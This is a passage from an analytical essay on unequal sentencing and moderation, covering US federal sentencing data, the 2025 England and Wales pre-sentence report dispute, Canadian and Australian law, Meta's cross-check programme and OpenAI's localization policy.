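The calculation has to allow for chance. Even two judges who sentence in the same way will have somewhat different average sentences, because one will happen to draw more serious cases. Comparing the raw averages for 1986–87 would have given a difference of about 31%, nearly double the estimate Anderson and colleagues reached after modelling these chance differences in caseload.

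Studies that use random assignment avoid the problem of artificial cases because the defendants and sentences are real, but averages can hide disagreement between judges. If one judge is harsh on drug dealers and lenient on fraudsters, and another is the reverse, their average sentences may be the same even though they would sentence the same defendant differently. Most of the judges in the 1974 experiment were severe in some cases and lenient in others, so comparing averages could miss much of the disagreement that Partridge and Eldridge found.

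It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from the guidelines. In 1986, Congress introduced severe mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes, which also limited judges' choices. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the guidelines governed only about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989, when most of the change occurred.

A smaller gap between judges' sentences doesn't guarantee that offenders serve more equal time in prison. The old parole board had its own guidelines and may already have evened out the time people served, but Congress abolished parole when it created the sentencing guidelines. Alschuler (2005) argues in *Disparity* that the board probably equalized time served at least as well as the sentencing guidelines did. He adds that the sentencing guidelines gave prosecutors much more influence over sentences, because the charge they chose now largely determined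 the sentencing range. Studies that compare judges can't measure how differently prosecutors use that power.

### Too much uniformity

In 1992, the law professor Stephen Schulhofer argued that the worst problem under the federal sentencing guidelines was excessive uniformity. He said judges often had to give the same sentence to people who deserved different ones, especially in drug cases. He blamed mandatory minimums and appeals court rulings that made it too hard to depart from the guidelines. Schulhofer also rejected a federal judge's claim that the guidelines had made disparity worse, because the evidence was too weak, but he warned that this didn't mean the guidelines had succeeded.

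Schulhofer partly agreed with Frankel. He wanted to keep guidelines but let them take more account of an offender's circumstances and need for rehabilitation. Frankel's argument is strongest when the same facts lead to prison before one judge and probation before another, and Schulhofer's when a rule leaves out facts that matter, as the federal guidelines did. According to *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis*, they gave nearly all the weight to the severity of the crime and the offender's criminal history.

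Alschuler gives an extreme example of a rule that was uniform but badly chosen. The guidelines once based sentences for selling LSD on the weight of the drug plus whatever carried it. Because sugar cubes are heavy, the sentence for selling LSD in them was three times as severe as for selling the same amount on blotter paper, and nineteen times as severe as for selling it pure. These differences would remain even if every judge applied the rule correctly and there was no gap between judges.

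The Sentencing Commission made a related mistake in a 1991 evaluation of its own guidelines. It matched earlier and later cases on the factors the guidelines treated as relevant, such as drug quantity, and found that sentences in matched cases now varied less. Alschuler objects that this result was almost inevitable, because the Commission had used its own view of proper sentencing to define equality. Judges before 1987, for instance, may have tried to give equal sentences to equally dangerous people, and so deliberately given different sentences to many people with equal quantities of drugs. The evaluation showed that judges had moved towards the Commission's standard, but not that they had become fairer.

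### Gaps between groups

Comparing groups involves the same choice of standard. *Federal criminal sentencing* (Topaz, Ning and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than half a million federal sentences from 2006 to 2020. Black defendants' sentences were about 19 months longer on average than White defendants'. Demographic factors and elements of the sentencing guidelines accounted for nearly 17 of those months. For Hispanic defendants, the raw gap was 5 months, and the same factors accounted for all of it.

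Topaz and colleagues regard 17 months of the gap for Black defendants as evidence that the system as a whole has unequal effects. They treat the unexplained remainder, about two months, as evidence that judges, prosecutors or defence lawyers may treat similar people differently. They don't conclude that only those two months are unwarranted.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's latest analysis of demographic differences, published in November 2023, covers more than 300,000 people sentenced in fiscal years 2017 to 2021, when the guidelines were advisory. After controlling for the information it had about each offence and person, the Commission found the following differences from White defendants of the same sex.

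| Group | Chance of probation | Length of prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 23.4% lower | 4.7% longer |
| Hispanic men | 26.6% lower | 1.9% longer |
| Black women | 11.2% lower | No significant difference |
| Hispanic women | 29.7% lower | 5.9% shorter |

The probation figures are relative differences in an uncommon outcome, since 94% of the people in the analysis went to prison. If 8 in 100 White men received probation, for example, a 23.4% lower chance would mean that about 6 in 100 comparable Black men did.

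The prison figures may understate the disparity. Suppose judges imprison some borderline Black defendants but give probation to similar White ones. Those Black defendants will mostly get short prison terms, which lower the average for Black prisoners and make the gap in sentence length look smaller. An enforcer's choice of whom to sanction can therefore distort any comparison that covers only the people it sanctioned.

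These gaps depend on which factors the analysis controls for. The Commission acknowledged that it lacked data on decisions by police and prosecutors and on some relevant parts of people's histories. If judges were responding to legitimate facts missing from the data, the analysis overstates the unwarranted disparity in their sentences. If prosecutors charged one group more harshly for the same conduct, controlling for the charge hides that unfairness.

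Criminal record raises this problem most sharply. In the imaginary court, 60 of the B burglars had an earlier conviction, compared with 20 of the A burglars. Suppose the two groups had always broken the law equally often, and the difference arose only because police watched B's neighbourhoods more closely. The raw gap of 4.8 months would then come entirely from policing, yet the controlled gap would be zero. Komarla (2026) argues more generally in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* that earlier convictions both reflect past bias and influence present sentences.

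If researchers leave out criminal records, they may attribute a difference in conduct to judges, because people with longer records may really have committed more crimes. Researchers can report the sentencing gap both with and without controlling for criminal record. The estimate with the control is more useful for asking whether judges treat people with the same file alike, and the estimate without it is more useful for asking how the whole system affects each group. Neither shows whether a court should compensate for earlier unfairness, a question that also arose in a 2025 dispute over sentencing guidance in England and Wales.

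### Statistics in a defendant's hands

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court required defendants who alleged racial bias to prove intentional discrimination in their own case, however large the disparity across the system. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 rejects that approach and lets defendants rely on statistics showing that prosecutors in their county sought more severe charges, or courts imposed more severe sentences, than in similar cases involving people of other races. A defendant must first present facts that indicate a "substantial likelihood" of a violation, and can then ask prosecutors for data before a full hearing. A later law extended the act to old convictions.

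The act doesn't specify which differences between cases researchers must control for, so the defence and prosecution can disagree about which defendants are similar. A defence lawyer might compare everyone in the county who committed a robbery with a gun, while the prosecutor might compare only those with the same criminal record. The prosecutor's comparison hides some of the unwarranted disparity if biased policing produced the records, but the defence's comparison overstates it if the records reflect worse conduct.

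Few courts have had to decide such arguments. Komarla cites a state committee that had found only three cases in which a trial court ruled on the merits of a statistical claim after a hearing. Defendants lost two of them. In those two, the courts rejected the expert's methods and criticised the defence for not naming people whom prosecutors had charged differently for similar conduct, so judges apparently still wanted to compare individual cases.

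Most defendants can't afford a statistician, and Komarla's non-profit organisation, Redo.io, has built a free tool to help. It holds 95,000 California prison records. A lawyer chooses which cases to compare, ordinary software calculates the statistics, and an AI model, GPT-5-mini, writes a report explaining them. The statistics can easily mislead. Suppose 30 of 100 Black defendants and 20 of 100 White defendants receive an extra penalty for using a gun. The relative risk, which compares the two probabilities, is

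0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5.

The odds ratio compares the two groups' odds of receiving the penalty, meaning the number who receive it divided by the number who don't. Those odds are 30 to 70 for Black defendants and 20 to 80 for White defendants, so the ratio is

(30 × 80) / (70 × 20) ≈ 1.7.

Both numbers are correct, but a lawyer would be misreading the odds ratio if they used it to tell a court that Black defendants were 70% more likely to get the penalty.

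Komarla tested 30 of the AI's reports. People with university training in statistics gave them an average score of 0.76 out of 1, and an AI judge gave them 0.71. The reports were weakest at explaining what small samples imply, where the human scores were about 0.6, and this is a serious weakness in court. In one comparison of Mexican and White prisoners, the odds ratio was 1.89, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 4.55, so the data are compatible with both no disparity and a very large one.

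The reports got a perfect score for attributing disparities to systemic factors and not to any racial group's inherent criminality. The instructions had told the model to do this, so the score mostly shows that it complied. Rejecting claims of inherent criminality is reasonable, but a gap alone doesn't show that bias in the system caused it, and the court often has to decide whether it did. The records also exclude cases that didn't end in a prison sentence, so the tool can't test for bias in the choice between prison and probation, where the federal gaps were largest.

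### What an audit must decide first

A group-relative enforcer produces disparity by design. Suppose our forum suspends 5% of users who post the word and come from communities that use it in friendship, and 80% of all other users who post it. The rule should produce roughly this gap of 75 percentage points, so we can't tell from the raw gap alone whether the moderator is biased.

If the word is acceptable in every community on one side of the comparison and in none on the other, auditors who control for community norms would have no users with the same norm to compare across the two sides. They would find no unwarranted disparity, however badly the forum had chosen its rule. The Sentencing Commission's 1991 evaluation made a similar mistake by accepting the rule's own definition of which cases were alike.

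The forum has to state which differences it counts as warranted, and why, before anyone looks at the results. It might say that a community's acceptance of the word justifies a lighter sanction only when the user reasonably expected the recipient to take it as friendly. Auditors could then check whether the moderator treats users who meet that condition alike across communities, and whether users who don't meet it escape suspension anyway. People who reject the forum's reason would still object to the rule, so the audit should also include the raw gap between communities so that they can see how much depends on that reason.

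The forum must also decide whether a user's earlier suspensions should count toward a new penalty. If an older moderation tool misclassified one community's dialect as abuse, members of that community will have longer records, and a rule that punishes repeat offenders more harshly will penalize them again for the tool's errors. Auditors who control for those records would report that the moderator treats equal cases equally. They should recheck a sample of the earlier suspensions before using them as a control.

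Researchers can repeat the 1974 experiment much more cheaply with AI, and some already give language models identical criminal cases that differ only in the defendant's group. A group-relative moderator may be right to change its decision in such a test, so auditors who change a user's community and get a different sanction need the forum's stated rule to tell whether the difference is warranted. No rule about group norms can justify a different sanction when auditors submit exactly the same post and account history twice.

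## Sentencing rules that refer to an offender's group

When researchers find an unexplained gap between groups, a court system has to decide whether its rules may mention those groups. In 2025, the body that writes sentencing guidelines for England and Wales disagreed with the government over this question. The dispute is relevant because people often confuse two reasons for taking an offender's group into account: that the offender's community permits the act, and that the justice system has treated the group worse than others. Canadian and Australian law help to distinguish them.

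### What a pre-sentence report does

The British dispute was about pre-sentence reports, in which a probation officer assesses a convicted person before the court chooses a sentence. The officer analyses the offence, its effect on any victim, the person's circumstances and the risk of reoffending, and proposes a sentence (Robinson and Wolcke, *Pre-Sentence Reports*, 2025). A full written report takes about 15 working days, but an officer can deliver a short oral one within an hour.

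Before giving an adult a community sentence or a prison sentence, a court must obtain a report unless it considers one unnecessary. Courts have often used that exception, and the number of reports fell by 44% between 2013 and 2023.

A report can count against the offender. The officer may tell the court that the offender has no idea how much harm they did, and may recommend prison. In the year to March 2025, courts followed 88% of recommendations for immediate custody but only 47% of those for community orders.

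### The guideline of March 2025

The Sentencing Council has 14 members, eight of them judges or magistrates. Courts must follow its guidelines unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. On 5 March 2025, the Council published a revised guideline on choosing between community and prison sentences, due to take effect on 1 April. It said a pre-sentence report would "normally be considered necessary" for offenders in certain cohorts.

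Spencer's *Two-Tier Justice*, a critical paper for the think tank Policy Exchange, reproduces the list. It included people at risk of a first prison sentence or of a sentence of two years or less, young adults, women, carers, and people who might have an addiction, a serious illness or a history of abuse. It also included anyone "from an ethnic minority, cultural minority, and/or faith minority community". A court could still decide that someone on the list didn't need a report, or that someone outside it did.

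Lord Justice William Davis, the Council's chairman, explained the minority cohort in a letter to the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts (Davis, 2025, *Imposition Guideline*). He gave one reason for including ethnic minorities and another for including cultural and faith minorities, and neither depends on any minority approving of crime. For some types of offence, offenders from some ethnic minorities are more likely than white offenders to go straight to prison, and nobody knows why. The Council thought that better information about each offender might reduce the difference. Judges may also know little about how cultural and faith minorities live, and a judge can't tell whether an offender's faith matters to the sentence without knowing something about it.

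The Council also had evidence that courts often lacked information they needed when sentencing. Robinson and Wolcke report that in one probation region in 2019–20, the share of ethnic minority defendants sentenced without a report ranged from 38% in Bedfordshire to 71% in Kent. Inspectors examined 51 reports on minority defendants and judged only 58% good enough.

The evidence that reports would close the gap was weaker. In *Imposition of community and custodial sentences guideline*, its response to the public consultation, the Sentencing Council noted that black offenders received community orders less often than white offenders. It acknowledged that this trend alone didn't show that its earlier guideline had caused the disparity, and claimed only that more reports "may be able to contribute" to reducing it.

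At that stage, only 17 of the 150 consultation responses opposed the list or something on it, and eight of those mentioned the minority cohort. The Conservative government then in office welcomed the guidance. Labour was in power when the Council published the final version.

### Why ministers objected

The new Lord Chancellor, Shabana Mahmood, asked the Council to delete the whole list. Mahmood (2025), in *The Imposition of Community and Custodial Sentences Guideline*, accepted that the disparity was "clearly real". Her argument ran roughly as follows:

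1. The causes of the disparity are complex and unclear, so deciding how the state should respond is a matter of policy.
2. People who answer to voters should make policy, and the Council doesn't answer to them.
3. Encouraging judges to request reports for one named group and not another is differential treatment.
4. Even the appearance of differential treatment damages confidence in the courts, and may leave minorities less safe.

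Steps 1 and 2 concern who should decide, and would apply even to an excellent list. Steps 3 and 4 concern the list itself. Mahmood wanted courts to use more reports, but to do so for everyone who needed one.

The Council refused. Davis (2025), in *The Imposition of community and custodial sentences guideline*, agreed that judges shouldn't devise general policies to correct racial imbalance. But he pointed out that judges impose the sentences, so each judge has a duty to avoid differences based on ethnicity, and can do so better when well informed. He conceded that a guideline would deserve criticism if it made prison less likely simply because of an offender's ethnicity. In his view this guideline didn't do that, because a report gives the court information without determining the sentence.

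### Is better information a lighter sentence?

Davis was right that obtaining a pre-sentence report and choosing a sentence are separate steps, but critics replied that the first affects the second. In the Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill* (2025), Mahmood said that a court may be less likely to imprison one offender than another if it has more information about the first. Spencer thought that in borderline cases the choice of who gets a report could determine who goes to prison.

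A little arithmetic shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the list raises the share of minority offenders who get a report by *r*, leaves everyone else's share unchanged, and a report lowers a minority offender's average chance of prison by *e* percentage points. The list then lowers the imprisonment rate of minority offenders by

*r* × *e*.

If the share of offenders with a report rises from 50% to 80% and each report lowers the chance of prison by 5 percentage points, the imprisonment rate falls by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. If reports make no difference on average, the list does not change the rate.

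Nobody has good estimates of *e* for England and Wales. The Centre for Justice Innovation, a charity, found that cases with a report were over ten times more likely to end in a community sentence, according to the Law Gazette. But courts probably ask for reports most often when they are already considering a community sentence, so much of that difference may have other causes. A better study of 6,118 Dutch defendants, which Robinson and Wolcke describe, matched those with a report to those without one by offence, sex, previous convictions and other characteristics. Low-risk defendants with a report went to prison less often than similar defendants without one. Dutch reports differ from English ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the finding gives some support to the critics' suspicion.

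The Council's reasoning also implies that reports do more than give judges neutral information. Reports could hardly reduce the excess of minority offenders in prison if they never made prison less likely for those offenders. The Council could reply that judges misjudge minority offenders more often, so a report corrects a mistake in those cases and makes less difference in others. If so, the list removes a disadvantage. But if a white offender without a report would have gained just as much from one, the list gives people in the named groups an advantage. No published evidence shows which is true.

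The first item on the list weakens the complaint considerably, because it covered anyone at risk of a first prison sentence, or of one lasting two years or less, whatever their ethnicity. Most people on the border between prison and a community order are facing short sentences, so the white men Spencer worried about would usually have qualified too. Naming minorities therefore probably added fewer reports than either side supposed, and it lost the Council a lot of public trust.

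The critics' argument is stronger when resources are scarce, because an overstretched probation service that writes a report for one person may have no time to write one for another. The Anglican bishop for prisons replied in the Lords debate that with enough resources everyone would have a full report, and that if courts have to set priorities, they should start with vulnerable people and groups with disproportionate outcomes (Hansard, *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill*, 2025). The bishop also asked why listing ethnic minorities had caused such shock when listing young adults and pregnant women had not. One possible answer is that pregnancy directly changes how prison would affect a person, while ethnicity is only a rough sign that a court may be missing something.

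### What the Act changed

The Council postponed the guideline the day before it was due to take effect, and Parliament passed a short Act that became law on 19 June 2025. The Act bars sentencing guidelines about pre-sentence reports from referring to offenders' "personal characteristics", including race, religion or belief, and cultural background. Ministers intended the term to cover sex, gender identity, physical disability and pregnancy too, so the ban applies to many more groups than the cohort that caused the dispute.

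The Act has little direct effect on individual cases. According to the government's announcement, *New law to ensure fairness for all in court*, judges can still request a report for anyone, and the general duty to obtain one is unchanged. The Ministry of Justice's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-Sentence Reports) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) add that the Council may still advise courts to consider an offender's personal circumstances. Earlier rulings also stand. In *R v Thompson*, the Court of Appeal called a report desirable for a woman who is pregnant or has recently given birth. In *R v Kurmekaj*, it held that the trial court should have requested one because the defendant had a traumatic upbringing and was a victim of modern slavery.

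A minority offender whose background matters can still get a report, but a judge or defence lawyer has to think to ask for one. The Council had wanted a list because judges sometimes wrongly believed that they already knew enough. The Act also relies on a distinction between characteristics and circumstances that several peers found hard to draw. One asked whether addiction was a characteristic or a circumstance, and thought it was a characteristic.

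The Act's effect would be hard to measure. The minority cohort never came into force, so there is no period when it applied to compare with the period since the Act. In December 2025, Robinson and Wolcke still listed the effect of sentencing people without a report as a gap in the research.

The *Sentencing Act 2026* later gave ministers more control over the Council. Since 22 March 2026, new guidelines have needed the consent of both the Lord Chancellor and the Lord Chief Justice. Either may refuse consent only when necessary to maintain public confidence in criminal justice, and must give Parliament the reason for refusing.

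### Canada: disadvantage can change the sentence

Canadian law goes further than the Council proposed, because an offender's Indigenous background can change the sentence itself. Section 718.2(e) of the Criminal Code, which Parliament added in 1996, requires courts to consider every reasonable alternative to prison for all offenders, "with particular attention to the circumstances of Aboriginal offenders".

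The Supreme Court of Canada interpreted section 718.2(e) of the Criminal Code in *R v Gladue* (1999). Jamie Gladue, a Cree woman, had pleaded guilty to manslaughter for stabbing her partner. The sentencing judge thought the section didn't apply to her because she lived in a town and not in an Aboriginal community. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that judges must consider the systemic and background factors that may have helped bring an Indigenous person before the court, such as poverty, dislocation and discrimination. They must also consider which procedures and sanctions might suit the person's heritage. Even so, the Court left her three-year sentence in place.

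Nobody in *Gladue* argued that Cree norms allowed a woman to kill her partner. Nor did anyone in *R v Ipeelee* (2012) argue that Inuit norms allowed the offence, in which an Inuk man with a long criminal record broke a supervision order by drinking. The Supreme Court reduced his sentence from three years to one. It also rejected the criticism that the section is a race-based discount. An Indigenous offender need not prove that a particular hardship caused the offence, which would often be impossible, but the hardship affects the sentence only if it bears on how much the offender is to blame or which sanction is likely to work.

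Group norms enter Canadian sentencing at one point, when a judge decides which sanction would suit an offender. The judge may learn that the offender's community puts more weight on repairing harm than on prison. These norms then help the judge choose a response to an act that the community condemns, but they give no reason to think the act less wrong.

The section hasn't achieved Parliament's aim of reducing the share of prisoners who are Indigenous. In 1997, according to figures given in *Gladue*, Aboriginal people were about 3% of Canada's population and 12% of federal prisoners. By the end of 2021, according to Canada's prison ombudsman, the Correctional Investigator, Indigenous people were about 5% of the population and 32% of federal prisoners. The section may still have had an effect, because the share might have risen faster without it. The share also depends on poverty, policing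 and the number of other people in prison, which sentencing judges don't control.

Judges also cannot choose an alternative to prison that a statute has removed. In *R v Sharma* (2022), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold limits that had prevented an Indigenous woman from serving her sentence in the community. Parliament repealed many such limits later that month.

### Australia: a ban on group norms

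Australia's federal rule deals with norms rather than disadvantage. Since 2006, section 16A(2A) of the Crimes Act 1914 has barred courts from using customary law or cultural practice to excuse a federal crime or to treat it as more or less serious. The same reform removed "cultural background" from the list of matters that courts had to consider.

The section followed public anger over a case in the Northern Territory. A 55-year-old Aboriginal man had assaulted and sexually abused a 14-year-old girl who was promised to him as a wife under customary law. The judge accepted that he believed this law entitled him to act as he did, and ordered him to serve only one month in prison. An appeal court raised that to 18 months in 2005. The argument for leniency depended on a norm of the man's community, and the girl harmed by it belonged to the same community. As with the cultural defence at trial,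 leniency based on norms is hardest to justify in such cases.

The federal limit would not have applied to that case, which involved an offence under the Territory's own law. Parliament extended the limit to the Territory's offences in 2007. Few people would plead custom for most federal crimes, such as tax fraud and drug smuggling, so the extension probably mattered more than the original rule.

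A ban on using norms still allows courts to consider evidence of hardship. In *Bugmy v The Queen* (2013), a case under New South Wales law, the High Court of Australia reviewed the sentence of an Aboriginal man who had grown up surrounded by alcohol abuse and violence. The Court declined to follow Canada, partly because New South Wales had no equivalent of section 718.2(e). It also said that judges shouldn't assume an offender had suffered deprivation just because he was Aboriginal. But it held that proven childhood deprivation can reduce an offender's blame, whether or not the offender is Aboriginal, and that judges should give it no less weight as the person grows older and commits more crimes.

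In 2017, the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended that sentencing laws across the country require courts to consider the systemic factors affecting Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. This change would bring those laws closer to Canada's.

| Rule | The group's norms | The group's disadvantage | The individual's circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 2025 guideline | Gave no reason for leniency, though a report might mention them | A reason to obtain a report | Could affect the sentence |
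| England and Wales, 2025 Act | No role in guidelines on reports | No role in guidelines on reports | Can justify a report and affect the sentence |
| Canada, section 718.2(e) | Can help to choose a suitable sanction | Judges must consider it | Decide how far disadvantage affects the sentence |
| Australia, federal limit | Can't make the crime more or less serious | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
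| New South Wales, *Bugmy* | Not at issue | Not enough without evidence about the offender | Proven deprivation can reduce blame |

### Two arguments that need different evidence

The argument from norms is the familiar one behind group-relative sanctioning, that an offender deserves a lighter sanction for doing what their community permits. The argument from disadvantage has quite different premises:

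1. Courts, police or other institutions have treated the offender's group worse than others.
2. That treatment may have affected this case, for example by leaving the judge ill-informed, giving the offender a longer record or making the offender less to blame.
3. So the court should find out whether it did, and allow for it if so.

The second argument, from disadvantage, does not depend on what the group permits. A minority might condemn burglary more fiercely than the majority does, while its members go to prison for it more often than equally guilty white burglars. The argument from disadvantage would be just as strong for a burglar from this minority, but the argument from norms would not support leniency and might even support a harsher sentence. By contrast, members of a rich and well-connected sect who think it honourable to cheat the tax office could appeal to their norms but not to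 disadvantage.

Refuting one argument therefore doesn't refute the other. Someone who thinks Australia was right to ban appeals to custom can consistently support *Gladue*. The objection that minorities don't approve of crime is a good reply to a careless cultural defence, but it doesn't apply to the Sentencing Council, which never suggested that they did.

The argument from disadvantage has its own weak point in step 2, because a particular member of a group may not have been treated as the group is on average. The daughter of two wealthy barristers, for example, may belong to an ethnic minority but have suffered none of the hardships a judge has in mind. How much this mistake matters depends on its consequences. Under the Council's list, the court would ask for a report on her, the officer would find nothing unusual, and the probation service would lose some hours of work. A rule that took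 three months off the sentence of everyone in her group would give her an undeserved benefit that no later step would correct. The case for mentioning groups is therefore stronger in rules about gathering information than in rules about the sanction itself, though Mahmood's worry about public confidence applies to both.

The global forum could face the same choice. If its AI moderator often mistakes one community's dialect for abuse, the forum might send posts in that dialect to a human reviewer before suspending anyone. The reviewer would apply the ordinary rule and wouldn't need to know what the community permits, so this is uniform sanctioning with an extra check for errors. Users from other communities could still complain that a human never looks at their posts. Mahmood's preferred remedy, a proper assessment for everyone who needs one, would meet that complaint if the forum had enough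 reviewers. Otherwise, the forum should measure where the moderator makes the most mistakes, use that to choose which posts get human review, and add any other community whose posts turn out to have the same problem.

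## Content moderation that varies by country, community or user

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, already gives some of its users the kind of extra human review that the forum might give one community. According to the Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, Meta chose these users largely for business reasons. It wasn't correcting for tools that misread their dialect.

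Extra review is one of four ways moderation commonly varies. All four can look like double standards, so it helps to ask whether the outcome in each case depends on the venue, the audience or the speaker.

### Four kinds of variation

A platform can block content in one country to obey that country's law. If the law bans insults to the king, the platform hides such posts from people there and leaves them up for everyone else. Whether a post is visible depends on where the reader is, not on the author's nationality. With a chatbot, the reader is also the person asking, so the answer depends on the law where the user is. A tourist in that country gets the restricted answer, and its citizens get the full one when they travel abroad.

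A platform can also apply one rule everywhere but interpret it in local context. A ban on slurs may cover a word in Kenya that means nothing in Canada. The moderator's decision then depends mainly on what the word conveys to the people who will read it.

Some platforms let communities write their own rules. On Reddit, volunteer moderators write them, and one community may ban jokes that another exists to share. Within a community, the same rules apply to regulars and first-time visitors, so how a post is treated depends on where it appears.

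Finally, a platform can use a different moderation process for some users, as Meta does. The same sentence, posted in the same place for the same readers, may then get different results depending on who posted it.

| Variation | Outcome depends on | Result for the forum's two users |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking to obey a country's law | Audience (where the reader is) | Readers in that country see neither post |
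| Local reading of one rule | Audience (what the word means to them) | Usually the same, since both wrote to the same person |
| Communities' own rules | Venue | The same |
| Different process for some users | Speaker | A listed user's post stays up for review, while an unlisted user's comes down |

Only moderation that varies by speaker can be group-relative in the strict sense. A strictly group-relative platform would have to identify the author's community and apply its norms, which none of the four practices requires. Meta's extra review varies by speaker, but a celebrity's post stays up because the celebrity is on a list, and nobody claims that celebrities have a norm permitting what the post contains.

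### Cross-check

The Board learned of Meta's cross-check programme in 2021, when it was reviewing Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook and asked whether his account had received different treatment. That September, the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. The documents showed that some staff considered exempting users "not publicly defensible". Meta then asked the Board for advice. The Board sent Meta 74 questions, and Meta fully answered 58.

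Meta justifies the cross-check programme by the scale of its moderation. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* explains that Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day. Cross-check is supposed to catch the most serious ones.

When Meta decides that an ordinary user's post breaks a rule, it normally takes the post down at once. If the author is on a cross-check list, the post stays up until more people have reviewed it. Those reviewers can also apply exceptions that ordinary moderators can't, such as an allowance for newsworthy content. The lists have included government leaders, some journalists and "business partners", a category that covers entertainers, news publishers and charities. The Oversight Board understood that category to also include major companies and celebrities.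 In late 2021, Meta also began selecting some posts for extra review because of their content, regardless of who wrote them.

There is a reasonable argument for taking more care with prominent accounts, because mistakenly removing a post that two million people would have read affects more people than removing one meant for twenty friends. But a harmful post from the same account also reaches two million people. Meta told the Board that decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, so a harmful post could stay up while it was spreading fastest.

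A rough calculation shows how much the delay matters. Suppose Meta flags 1,000 posts by listed users, of which 900 really break the rules and 100 don't. Extra review rescues 80 of the 100 harmless posts but leaves the other 900 up for five days. Let *b* be the benefit of keeping one harmless post up, and *h* the harm that one violating post does per day. The extra review is worthwhile only if

80*b* > 900 × 5 × *h*, or roughly *b* > 56*h*.

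These figures are invented. Real ones would be hard to get, because Meta showed the Oversight Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check made its decisions more accurate.

The Board found that cross-check treated users unequally. Listed users got more time and a better chance of an exception, and the criteria for listing weren't transparent. Business partners had a clearer way to get listed than journalists and civil society groups did, although mistakes about journalists may matter more to the public.

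The Board made 32 recommendations. It said Meta should hide seriously violating posts while reviewers look at them, which would lower *h* in the calculation above, and employ enough reviewers to avoid a backlog, which would shorten the five days. The Board also wanted Meta to separate people listed for human rights reasons from those listed for business reasons, publish its criteria, and let anyone who met them apply. Business partners who kept breaking the rules would lose their protection. Meta would publicly label state actors, political candidates and business partners on the lists.

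Meta accepted some of this. It agreed to separate the two kinds of user where it could, and to use reviewers who know the language and region wherever possible. It would publish the categories of user on its lists but not all the detailed criteria, because people might use them to game the system. It rejected an open application process for much the same reason, and it wouldn't disclose who was on the lists. Meta also declined to send listed users special notice of rule changes, saying this would give them preferential treatment. This objection is strange because Meta was already leaving those users' posts up while it removed other people's. In April 2024, it renamed the list-based part of the programme Secondary Sensitive Entity Review.

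Cross-check resembles the Sentencing Council's list for pre-sentence reports, because both give some people's cases closer review without formally changing the rule. But the Council wanted to reduce an unexplained gap between groups, whereas Meta chose many of the users it included for their commercial value. A user's follower count may be relevant to how carefully Meta should check a decision, but not to whether a joke is abusive.

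### One rule with local meanings

In early 2025, a Facebook user in Kenya commented that a statement by former deputy president Rigathi Gachagua was meant for "tugeges". Gachagua is Kikuyu, a member of Kenya's largest ethnic group. A year earlier, Meta had added the word to its list of slurs for Swahili-language markets because it understood the word as an attack on the intelligence of Kikuyu people. An automated tool removed the comment, and the user received a strike. A human moderator rejected the appeal.

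The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* reversed that decision on 9 December 2025. Experts told the Board that people had used the word during the 2022 election for Kikuyu voters who seemed to vote without thinking. It had since come to mean anyone who follows a politician blindly, whatever their ethnicity. The Board concluded that the word no longer counted as a slur when the user posted it, and arguably hadn't in January 2024 either. Meta had already dropped the word from its list and restored the comment after the Board began asking questions, but by then it had been down for five months.

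The Board considered what the word conveyed in Kenyan politics, not whether the commenter was Kikuyu, so its answer would protect anyone who used the word in the same way. This is uniform sanctioning by a moderator who has found out what people mean.

Even with local help, it was hard to establish how offensive the word was. In June 2024, Kenya's official commission on social cohesion warned that the word "demeans and dehumanizes people" but didn't classify it as hate speech. A Kenyan coalition on free expression saw it as ordinary political language. Meta's list couldn't reflect this disagreement, because a word was either on it or off it. The list also went out of date quickly, since the word's meaning had shifted within about two years.

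The case also involved a difference in enforcement between countries. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would rely more on user reports, and less on automation, to find hateful posts. It kept automatic removal in Kenya because of the election due in 2027. In another country, the same comment might have stayed up until somebody complained. Meta had a serious reason for the exception, since post-election violence in Kenya killed 1,200 people in 2008 and similar incidents followed the 2017 elections. But automatic removal also meant more mistakes about political speech as the country prepared to vote.

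A speaker's identity can sometimes be evidence of what they mean. Meta lets people use slurs about themselves, but it removed posts from Brazil, Greece and Germany in which people did so, as its *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) and *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) record.

### What OpenAI will and won't localize

Chatbots raise the same questions when they refuse to answer or leave something out. OpenAI's policy statement *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) explains how the company adapts ChatGPT for particular countries. OpenAI was already testing a version for students in Estonia that used the local curriculum.

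Under the policy, localization may change ChatGPT's language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. For example, a localized ChatGPT could discuss a border dispute more formally, but it couldn't leave out one side's case because the local government disliked it. If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, it must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. ChatGPT must also identify anything it has added.

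These promises build on the Model Spec, a public document about how OpenAI's models should behave. The October 2025 version sets out two kinds of "red-line principles" (OpenAI, 2025). Some cover every use of OpenAI's models. Nobody may use the models for persecution, mass surveillance or other severe harms, or to manipulate people, exclude them on a large scale or erode their participation in civic life. OpenAI also promises to protect users' privacy. These principles are close to a common floor, since no local norm can override them.

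Other promises cover only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Users of those products should have easy access to safety-critical information and be able to learn the important rules behind the model's behaviour. Localization must not override any principle above the level of a "guideline", the weakest kind of instruction in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* mentions a further promise for these products, never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages, which are instructions that OpenAI adds to a conversation and that users may not see.

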